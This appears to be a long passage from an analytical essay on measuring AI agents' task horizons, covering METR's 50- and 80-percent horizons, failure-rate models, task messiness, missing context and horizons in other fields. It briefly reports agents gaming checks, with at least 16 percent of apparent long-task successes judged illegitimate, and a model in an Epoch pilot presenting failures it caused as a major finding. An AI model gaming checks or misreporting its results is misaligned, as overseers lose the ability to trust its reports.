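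Other tests of professional work also suggest that task length is a poor guide to how well AI will perform when the kind of work changes. Brand and Burnham compared the index with GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, and with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law from the company Mercor. GDPval tasks took professionals seven hours on average, and by February 2026 experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's 74 percent of the time. APEX-Agents tasks took only two hours, but the top score was 30 percent. The tests use different grading methods, and part of the gap exists because Mercor deliberately made its tasks hard for models.

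If short projects were no easier than long ones, as these findings suggest, length explains little of GPT-5's low score in 2025. The causes must lie in the type of work and the standard that evaluators applied.

### What an all-or-nothing verdict hides

The automation rate gives no credit for partial success. An empty file and a good animation with one missing scene both count as failures, even though a client could use the animation after an hour of repairs. A small improvement in agents can therefore raise the score sharply.

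A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every project has ten parts, the client needs all of them, and the agent has the same independent chance of getting each part right. With a 69 percent chance per part, the agent completes 0.69^10 of the projects, or 2.4 percent. At 83 percent it completes 16 percent, and at 91.5 percent it completes 41 percent. These completion rates are close to the best scores of October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the seventeenfold rise in the automation rate could reflect a rise of only about a third in the agents' chance of getting each part right.

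Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they also had evaluators compare agents with one another. They converted the evaluators' choices into Elo ratings, which are best known from chess, and fixed the human professionals at 1,000. A difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated agent. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, so evaluators should prefer Manus in about 64 percent of comparisons. It is much harder to judge the gap between the two agents from their automation rates, which differ by only four projects.

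Partial scores from other tests show that an agent can do much of a task well and still fail it. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports a pass rate and an average score for each agent on 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 percent of the tasks, but its average score was 77.4 percent. Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro both passed 43.4 percent, with average scores of 71.6 and 74.4 percent respectively.

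The pass rate is still the right measure for someone who wants to hand over a job completely. A partial score tends to make agents look better than they are, since the points they miss may be the hardest to fix. Partial scores are more useful for seeing whether agents are improving and for estimating what they are worth to someone willing to finish the work.

### Projects and jobs

A freelance project is closer to real employment than a test task is, but Brand and Burnham argue that it is still much tidier than a job. The agent receives one fixed set of instructions and delivers one set of files, whereas human workers ask what the client wants, show a draft and change their approach after feedback. The brief and input files also contain everything the project requires and little else. An office worker has to find the relevant material among many files and applications, and remember company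 policies that the instructions don't repeat.

Brand and Burnham accept that this tidiness is fairly natural for freelance work, since a freelancer knows little about the client's business anyway. But they object to treating a high score as evidence that AI could replace whole professions. They expect something closer to what has happened in programming, where people spend less time producing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

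In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this difference by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks came from five areas, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

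*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models. A competent researcher would have rejected the whole report for that mistake, however many of the other criteria it met.

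The next month, Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Even the top two models on Epoch's index of general AI capability fell short.

Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3 percent of the freelance projects, and bad luck on a small test probably doesn't explain the contrast. An agent with a 41.3 percent chance of success on each of 11 independent tasks would fail all of them only about three times in a thousand. The standards differ, though. A deliverable on the Remote Labor Index only has to match one freelancer's version, minor flaws included, while one at Epoch must satisfy every criterion to pass.

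Epoch also removes tasks that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Agents could therefore score zero on the remaining tasks while taking over a growing part of Epoch's work.

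## The gap between succeeding half the time and four times in five

METR's headline horizons are the lengths of tasks an agent completes half the time. People who hand over a whole job usually want better odds of getting usable work back, but at higher success rates, the tasks an agent can handle are much shorter.

### Horizons at other success rates

Taking the reciprocal of METR's success curve, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), and subtracting 1 gives (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, where h is the 50-percent horizon and β sets the curve's steepness:

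t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80-percent horizon, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). METR calculates its 80-percent horizons from the same fitted curve as its 50-percent horizons and does not measure them separately, so the ratio between the two depends only on β.

METR usually finds that the 80-percent horizon is close to one fifth of the 50-percent horizon. If it is exactly one fifth, then 4^(1/β) is 5 and β is about 0.86. The 90-percent horizon is then about 1/13 of the 50-percent horizon, the 95-percent horizon about 1/30 and the 99-percent horizon about 1/200. An agent with a 50-percent horizon of five hours would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person one hour, 90 percent of those that take 23 minutes and 99 percent of those that take about a minute and a half.

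The 99-percent figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99-percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the estimate, since a perfect agent would score only 99 percent if one task in a hundred were broken. The choice of β also matters far more at this level. Lowering β from 1 to 0.6 divides the 80-percent horizon by 2.5 and the 99-percent horizon by about 21.

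### The measured gap

Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that 80-percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50-percent ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for two later models. OpenAI's o3 had a 50-percent horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80-percent horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. For GPT-5, the ratio was 5.5.

The table below shows newer results, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied from METR's data file in October 2026. These results use the larger task suite and the corrected fitting procedure.

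| Model | 50-percent horizon | 80-percent horizon | 95 percent interval, 80-percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 21 to 105 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 32 to 132 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 27 to 170 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 52 to 159 minutes | 4.3 |
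| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 24 to 109 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.6 to 6.7 hours | 5.6 |

Most of the ratios are between four and a little over six, much as in 2025. Opus 4.6 is the exception, but its ratio of ten is probably misleading. The few failures on very short tasks that lengthened its 50-percent horizon also shortened its 80-percent one. When METR changed those failures to successes, the 80-percent horizon rose to more than two hours and the ratio fell to about four. When METR tried several other curves and corrected for errors in the human times, most of the ratios for Opus 4.6 were between five and six.

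The choice of horizon can also change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50-percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80-percent horizon. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable.

The gap shows little sign of widening. In the original analysis, the doubling times of the two horizons differed by one day. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 50-percent horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80-percent horizon 3.8-fold. METR also tested which version of its curve best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The best version gave every model the same β, and therefore the same ratio between the two horizons, about 5.2. Differences between models in the published ratios may therefore be mostly noise. METR's file has no figures for models newer than Mythos Preview, so the gap may have changed since April 2026.

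The ratio for any single model is uncertain. Errors in the human times probably make METR's 80-percent horizons too short by about 20 percent, though METR cannot rule out 50 percent or no error at all. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, so a small change in a model's results can move an 80-percent horizon in that range a long way. GPT-5's horizon was in that range, while those of the newer models in the table are above it.

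The ratio also depends on the fitting method. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies a different procedure to METR's original data and reports a β of 1.11 for GPT-5. That implies a ratio of 3.5, compared with 5.5 from METR's figures.

### The gap in months

Because the two horizons double at about the same pace, the gap between them is a fixed delay. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, which take 16 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025. If it doubles every 3.6 months, midway between METR's estimates for growth since 2023 and since 2024, the delay is about eight months. The next table extends the calculation to higher success rates, using the same β of 0.86.

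| Success rate | Fraction of the 50-percent horizon | Delay, doubling every 7 months | Delay, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/5 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 1/13 | 26 months | 13 months |
| 95% | 1/30 | 35 months | 18 months |
| 99% | about 1/200 | 54 months | 28 months |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50-percent horizon of one hour on the larger suite. The first model in Metavert's table with an 80-percent horizon above an hour is GPT-5.2, released ten months later. If horizons double roughly every 130 days, as METR estimates for models since 2023, a fivefold gap between the 50-percent and 80-percent horizons implies a delay of almost exactly ten months. The agreement is partly luck, because the intervals are wide, but the delay was clearly shorter than the older doubling time would suggest.

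Even an 80-percent horizon on METR's tasks is not a safe guide to how much real work an agent can take over. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times OpenAI's 80-percent figure for its internal work.

### Ord's constant failure rate

METR chose the logistic curve because it fits the data reasonably well, and the curve does not explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50-percent horizon is its half-life:

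p = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it again the next day. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both.

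The model would hold if a long task consisted of many small steps that all had to succeed, and the agent could not recover from a failed one. The steps need not be equal in length. An hour's work could be six ten-minute steps, or one 20-minute step and forty one-minute steps, and the overall success rate would be the same.

In this model, the 80-percent horizon is about a third of the 50-percent one, because an agent with an 80 percent chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has about a 50 percent chance of completing all three (0.8^3 is 0.51). The 90-percent horizon is about one seventh of the 50-percent one, and the 99-percent horizon about one seventieth. With a seven-month doubling time, Ord estimates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of a given length about one year after they reach 50 percent, and 99 percent success about four years after. The model also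 explains why the two measured horizons grow at the same pace, since halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well overall as METR's curve, although his has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the measured ratio was about a quarter, not far from the predicted third.

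People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that were around an hour and a half long, and more than 20 percent of those that were 12 hours long. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the predicted success rate is 0.4 percent. (Ord's paper gives about 6 percent, but that does not follow from his formula.) Ord suggests people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also points out that the data combine people of different abilities. The strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the group's success rate would fall slowly even if each person failed at a constant rate.

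The choice of curve strongly affects predictions for tasks far beyond an agent's horizon. At 11.5 hours, the median length of the freelance projects, METR's curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed about 20 percent of the time. Ord's curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts 3 percent, close to the 1.7 percent that GPT-5 achieved on those projects. This match doesn't establish that length explains the low score, because a constant failure rate also predicts that agents would complete short projects far more often than long ones, and the Remote Labor Index shows no such pattern.

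### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis. In a blog post that Zhao quotes, he concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Analyses like his use a Weibull curve, a more flexible formula with an extra number, κ. The failure rate falls during a task if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ equals 1 and rises if κ is above 1. In January, Fergus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models.

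These values also fit the measured gap better than a constant rate does. If κ is 0.7, the 80-percent horizon is one fifth as long as the 50-percent horizon, and the 99-percent horizon is about 1/400 as long. METR's curve, given the same 50- and 80-percent horizons, predicts a 99-percent horizon about twice that length.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reported in September that the failure rate rises during long tasks, which would mean that an agent halfway through still has the riskiest part ahead. Mittal gave nine models artificial tasks that could be made longer by adding steps, such as updating account balances or following a hidden chain of links, and a program checked the answers. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last third, and models rarely recovered after making an error.

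On the chain task, success could drop abruptly as steps were added. The open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four steps and 87 percent of the time with eight. A constant failure rate per step would give 76 percent at 16 steps, but the model succeeded only 13 percent of the time. Long context did not seem to be the cause, because performance fell faster when Mittal shortened the history given to the models.

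This is direct but limited evidence that failure rates can rise. Most of the models were small or old by 2026, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the tasks left little room to repair a mistake. The drop in accuracy per step is also weak evidence, because if one wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy declines even when the chance of making the first mistake stays the same.

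In November, Zhao argued that horizon curves cannot settle the question because they combine two effects. An agent's failure rate may change as it works through a task, and tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would complete about 73 percent of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, that figure would imply 28 percent at four hours and 8 percent at eight. The agent would actually complete 45 and 36 percent, because nearly all its successes at those lengths come from the easier group. Combining the two groups makes the failure rate appear to fall during a task, although it is constant within each one.

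Zhao proves that any METR curve with a β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of this kind. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the failure rate rises, so better measurements of the curves would not show which explanation is correct. A β of 1 or less means that the 80-percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50-percent one, which is true of every model in the table above.

Repeated attempts can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task should equal the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task, since either way the agent has to get through two hours of work without failing. If the rate rises during a task, the agent should be more likely to succeed at both short attempts than at the long one, and if it falls, less likely.

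Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual attempts and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original suite, the rate appeared to rise, even when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches, which makes shared technical faults less likely to distort the comparison. On the larger suite, Zhao could make the same comparison for five leading models, and the rate appeared to rise for three. But when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, none of the ten leading models in the larger suite showed a clear rise.

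The test also depends on assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear result could mean either that agents become more likely to fail as mistakes accumulate or that long tasks are harder for them from the start than the human times suggest. Telling these apart would take an experiment like Mittal's, in which the same task comes in several lengths, but with current models and realistic work.

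The evidence that the failure rate falls is therefore weak, and the fivefold gap between the two horizons doesn't show that it does. The dispute has little effect on the 80-percent horizon, because METR's data constrain it fairly well whatever causes the gap, but it matters more for predicting the 99-percent horizon and for deciding whether to check an agent's work partway through.

### When retries and checks can close the gap

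Retries help a lot if an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, but not at all if it always fails the same half. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these two cases, always solving about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solving another third, and sometimes solving the rest.

Suppose GPT-5 has an even chance on each attempt at the tasks it sometimes solves. With one attempt per task, its overall success rate is 50 percent. A second attempt after each failure raises the rate to 58 percent, and a third raises it to 63 percent. Further retries can't raise it past 67 percent, because a third of the tasks are beyond GPT-5's ability. After one failed attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding on the next attempt is only about one in six. If GPT-5 instead had an even chance on every task, two attempts would give a success rate of 75 percent and three would give 88 percent.

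Other results show the same consistency. In METR's data, all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, according to a figure Zhao takes from Nguyen and Fithian. If the attempts were independent, the expected figure would be about 60 percent. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding on all of four attempts. That length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50-percent horizon. It would be about seven times shorter if tasks of the same length were all equally hard for an agent, assuming a fivefold gap between the 50- and 80-percent horizons.

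Agents are therefore more dependable on some tasks than the 80-percent horizon suggests, and less dependable on others. Someone who has watched an agent complete one kind of two-hour job several times can reasonably give it another, even if its 80-percent horizon is 25 minutes. The horizon describes the risk for someone who knows only how long the task is.

When an agent fails because of occasional slips rather than missing abilities, checking during the task works much better than checking at the end. An agent with a 93.3 percent chance of success on each of a job's ten equal parts has a 50 percent chance overall. If a perfect check at the end lets the agent redo the whole job once, the success rate rises to 75 percent. If the same check follows every part and lets the agent retry that part once, the rate rises to 96 percent, with far less repeated work. Mittal recommends step-by-step checks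 because early mistakes usually went uncorrected in those experiments. Such checks would not help with a part that the agent cannot do at all.

Real checks are also fallible, and agents sometimes exploit them. Metavert reports METR's finding that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Retrying makes this worse, because each attempt is another chance for bad work to pass. If a check accepts one bad result in ten, an agent that cannot do the task has a 41 percent chance of passing within five attempts.

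## Messy tasks, missing context and other kinds of work

The 50-percent and 80-percent horizons describe performance on METR's test tasks. Most paid work is messier than those tasks, depends more on background knowledge, and often has little to do with programming. Agents do worse under each of these conditions, but by very different amounts.

### Rating tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness factors", features that tend to make real work harder than tests. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task has. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

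A task gets a point if the agent can use up something it cannot replace, such as a limited number of guesses. It gets another if a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20 percent chance of doing irreversible damage in the first half of the work. It can also get points if conditions change while the agent does nothing, if an opponent can exploit the agent's errors, or if it is hard to tell what caused a result. METR's example of the last is a computer system that sometimes slows down for reasons unrelated to an engineer's changes, so the engineer can't tell whether the latest change caused the latest slowdown.

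Several factors concern the goal, such as whether the agent has a ready way to check its answer and whether a result could meet the written instructions and still be useless. For example, a request for a small, accurate language model may not mention speed, but a model that takes a minute to produce each word would be too slow to use.

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so Kwa and colleagues first predicted each task's success rate from its length and then compared the prediction errors with the messiness scores. Each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not (R² = 0.25).

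The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They give no figure for ordinary office work, but by their definitions a typical project in the Remote Labor Index would probably score about five. It is a real job, a person judges the result, the client has unstated requirements, the exact standard is unclear, and the agent has no ready-made test of its work. Most of the other factors are absent, because the brief is fixed, nothing changes during the work, and the agent can start again after a mistake.

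By this count, the freelance projects are only about two factors messier than METR's average task. GPT-5's success curve predicts about 20 percent success at the projects' median length of 11.5 hours, and subtracting 8 points per extra factor leaves about 5 percent. Messiness can also be treated as extra length. With a β of 0.86, a fall from 50 to 42 percent is equivalent to making the task 46 percent longer. Lengthening the projects by that much for each extra factor gives a prediction of about 13 percent. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent, so messiness probably explains only part of the shortfall.

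The two methods produce very different results for much messier work. Subtraction turns a 50 percent success rate into 3 percent for a research paper that scores 9 for messiness, and into an impossible negative number for one that scores 15. If each factor instead makes a task 46 percent longer, the horizon is nine times shorter for the first paper and almost 90 times shorter for the second. Kwa and colleagues offer the 8-point figure only as a rough summary, and their suite has no tasks messy enough to test which extrapolation is better.

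The 8-point figure may also be too high, because the researchers chose factors they expected to be hard for the models of the time. They warn that the ratings may work less well for much older or newer models.

A small experiment shows that such expectations can be wrong. Kwa and colleagues took a task that required finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 percent. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

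### Growth on messier tasks

Agents improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, which is the most important result for forecasting. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves of the suite between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in the messier half. If the same is true of work in general, messiness delays agents by a fixed time without slowing their progress.

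The same gain in percentage points can reflect different growth in horizons. A rise from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the odds of success by nine, while a rise from 40 to 80 percent multiplies them by six. Agents started from a lower success rate on the messier tasks, so their horizons on those tasks probably grew at least as fast as on the less messy ones.

Witkin emphasises the success rate rather than its growth. He says no model in METR's chart exceeded 30 percent on the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are closer to real work. His figure must refer to the longer tasks, since the 40-point rise rules it out for the shorter ones. The low success rate is a good reason not to treat the published horizons as horizons for real work, but it doesn't show that growth is slow.

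A bigger problem is that the comparison covers a narrow range of messiness. Even the messiest task in the suite had a lower messiness score than writing a research paper would. A program graded every task, and none required agents to work with other people. METR points out that most jobs lasting months require collaboration, so it is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. The result is good evidence that mild messiness did not slow progress up to May 2025, but we can infer little from it about work with ten or more of these factors.

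METR's 2026 explanation of its horizons still cites the original ratings. More recent evidence comes from the least messy software tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from early 2026, estimates that agents' 50-percent horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's suite. Its author had expected it to be four times longer. On such tasks, an agent can write tests and keep revising its program until they pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision.

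Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark tests whether agents can rebuild programs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reimplemented a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The model had probably seen the original program in training, but agents also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised.

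The same post estimates that horizons on randomly chosen jobs inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as on METR's suite, and that this gap is not growing rapidly. By these ratios, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about six working weeks on the tidiest software and four to six hours on company jobs. These are one person's estimates, based largely on using the models, but they suggest that METR's tasks are much closer to company work than to the tidiest projects.

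A commenter on the post questions whether the longest tidy tasks are as long as they seem. The commenter argues that a large team could rebuild a program from existing tests even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole program, so the relevant horizon might be days or a week. The author agrees that this is reasonably likely. The objection is consistent with METR's rule that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task.

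The post also warns against assuming equal growth everywhere, because its author thinks agents' judgment is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. This gap would matter most for work with unclear goals, which METR's comparison barely covers.

But such impressions can miss progress that has not yet produced usable work. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models tried to reproduce an experiment from a research paper. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but the number of requirements that models met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The test shows that slow improvement can go unnoticed. Because it covers a single task that is mostly programming, it does not show that judgment has been improving quickly.

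### What outsiders don't know

METR's tasks need little context, the background knowledge that experienced staff have but the instructions leave out. Someone who maintains a program remembers past faults, knows where to look in the code and can tell whether the organisation wants a quick repair or a thorough one. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with five real requests for changes to METR's own analysis software, one of which they split in two to make six tasks.

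The software's maintainers made the changes as part of their jobs, and contractors from METR's usual pool then tried some of the same ones. Maintainers judged the results as they would a colleague's code. The table shows the four changes for which Kwa and colleagues report both groups' times.

| Change | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time for the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
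| Correct a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| Part of the divided request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

The lowest ratio is probably an underestimate. The contractor who attempted the statistical correction submitted code that still needed changes before the maintainers could use it, so finishing the job would have taken more than 113 minutes.

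Kwa and colleagues gave the same six tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Adding the comments took a maintainer five minutes, yet none of the models succeeded in about 30 attempts. The researchers concluded that contractors' times predicted the agents' results reasonably well, but maintainers' times did not.

We can check this with METR's success curve for the three changes that took maintainers five minutes and contractors an average of 81 minutes. The predictions below use each model's horizon from the 2025 paper and a β of 0.86.

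| Model | Predicted from maintainers' time | Predicted from contractors' time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 13% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 82% | 29% | 48% |
| o1 | 86% | 35% | 58% |

GPT-4o did almost exactly as well as contractors' times predict, but the other two models scored about halfway between that prediction and the one based on maintainers' times. The scores include partial credit, so they are somewhat higher than success rates would be. The experiment shows that maintainers' times make agents look too good, but it covers only three changes, too few to show that contractors' times are exactly right.

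Contractors and agents also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often had to look up what unfamiliar tools were for, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the code.

### Converting outsiders' hours into insiders' hours

METR measures task horizons by how long the tasks take outsiders. A task that takes an outsider eight hours would take an insider 96 minutes if the insider were five times faster, or 27 minutes if the insider were 18 times faster. The geometric mean of the four ratios in METR's experiment is about 12, which gives 40 minutes.

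These conversions assume that the ratio of outsider to insider time stays the same for longer jobs, but the longest of the four changes timed for both groups took an insider only 20 minutes. Contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on each change, whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20. They may have needed about 80 minutes to learn unfamiliar software. If that extra time were the same for every job, a job that takes an outsider eight hours would take an insider six hours and 40 minutes.

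Kwa and colleagues' check of SWE-bench Verified gives some support to the idea that learning unfamiliar code adds a fixed amount of time to a task. The benchmark's time estimates assume that the engineer already knows the code. For four of the easiest repairs, estimated at about four minutes, contractors took 33 minutes on average (geometric mean). For two repairs estimated at two hours, they took about two hours and 12 minutes. The ratio of actual to estimated time fell from eight to 1.1, but six repairs are too few to settle the matter and the estimates may be wrong.

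The time an outsider needs to learn the context is less likely to be fixed when work depends on years of decisions, customers and unwritten rules. An outsider can learn enough about a program to repair one fault in an hour or so, but reorganising the whole program might require knowing why each part exists. An insider might be four to eight times faster at such work, even on a long job, so an eight-hour horizon would correspond to one or two hours of an insider's work. For a self-contained repair, the same horizon could correspond to most of an insider's working day.

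The trend also depends on which conversion is right. If the ratio is constant, missing context causes a fixed delay. If missing context instead accounts for a fixed number of minutes, the disadvantage almost disappears as horizons grow. The disadvantage could also get worse if longer jobs depend on disproportionately more inside knowledge.

Agents may have an advantage here because they read so quickly. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes them as extremely good, compared with people, at absorbing a complicated situation that someone has written down clearly. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an agent with a one-month horizon might pick up context on the job, as new employees do. Neither would help much if the information exists only in colleagues' heads and the agent can't ask them.

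Witkin sees the large ratios as evidence that METR's human times are inflated. He argues that a task labeled as five hours might take a better-suited engineer only one, so the label exaggerates what agents can do. METR agrees that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job.

Whether to measure a task by an experienced employee's hours or an outsider's depends on whom the agent would replace. Witkin's objection is right for an employer who wants to replace an experienced member of staff. A client who hires a freelancer pays for an outsider's hours, because the freelancer also has to start from the brief. Missing context therefore explains little of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, but it matters a great deal for jobs inside a company.

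### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. On software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve using websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. METR estimated that performance on these tasks was about two years behind.

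The comparison is rougher than METR's main measurements. For many benchmarks, METR had only an overall score for each model, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and it often had to estimate how long the tasks take humans. The claim that time horizons grow similarly on computer-use tasks depends heavily on one benchmark, OSWorld. METR also expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on.

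Growth rates varied by field. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR inferred from how far cars travelled before a driver took over, doubled only about every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time. METR could not include Waymo, which it believes is far ahead of Tesla, so the slow growth may be specific to Tesla rather than typical of self-driving.

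In some fields, a time horizon isn't a meaningful measure. Models answered questions about hour-long videos correctly more than half the time, and the length of the video hardly affected their scores. According to METR, this is because answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps.

Several newer studies cover fields close to METR's own. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research, which timed ten security professionals on hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about three hours on those tasks, a quarter of METR's estimate for the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own hacking tasks and reports horizons at 80-percent success. In February 2026, it cut its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and two later models did better than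 the new estimate predicted.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* covers unusual machine-learning problems and reports a 38-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. That figure relies on other AI models' estimates of how long the problems would take people. The benchmark's creator checked three of the tasks and guessed they would take people only a third to an eighth as long as the models estimated. The range in the table reflects his guesses.

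| Field | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions (2025) | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | METR |
| Operating websites and desktop programs (2025) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar | METR |
| Offensive cybersecurity (2026) | about 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 | The Decoder |
| Unusual machine-learning problems (2026) | 38 hours, or about 5 to 13 with shorter human times | 4.8 to 5.7 months | *WeirdML Time Horizons* |

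The doubling times are much closer to one another than the horizons are. But all of these tasks are done on a computer and have answers that a program can check, so we can't tell from them whether growth is equally fast in work such as nursing or management, which METR names as two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

Agents' computer use has since improved enough to outdate the 2025 comparison. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* put the typical OSWorld task at about 112 seconds for a person. People completed about 73 percent of the tasks, and the best systems of the time a little over 40 percent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86 percent in August. The tasks are too short for this score to measure the model's horizon, but it shows that agents are no longer stuck on simple mouse-and-keyboard work.

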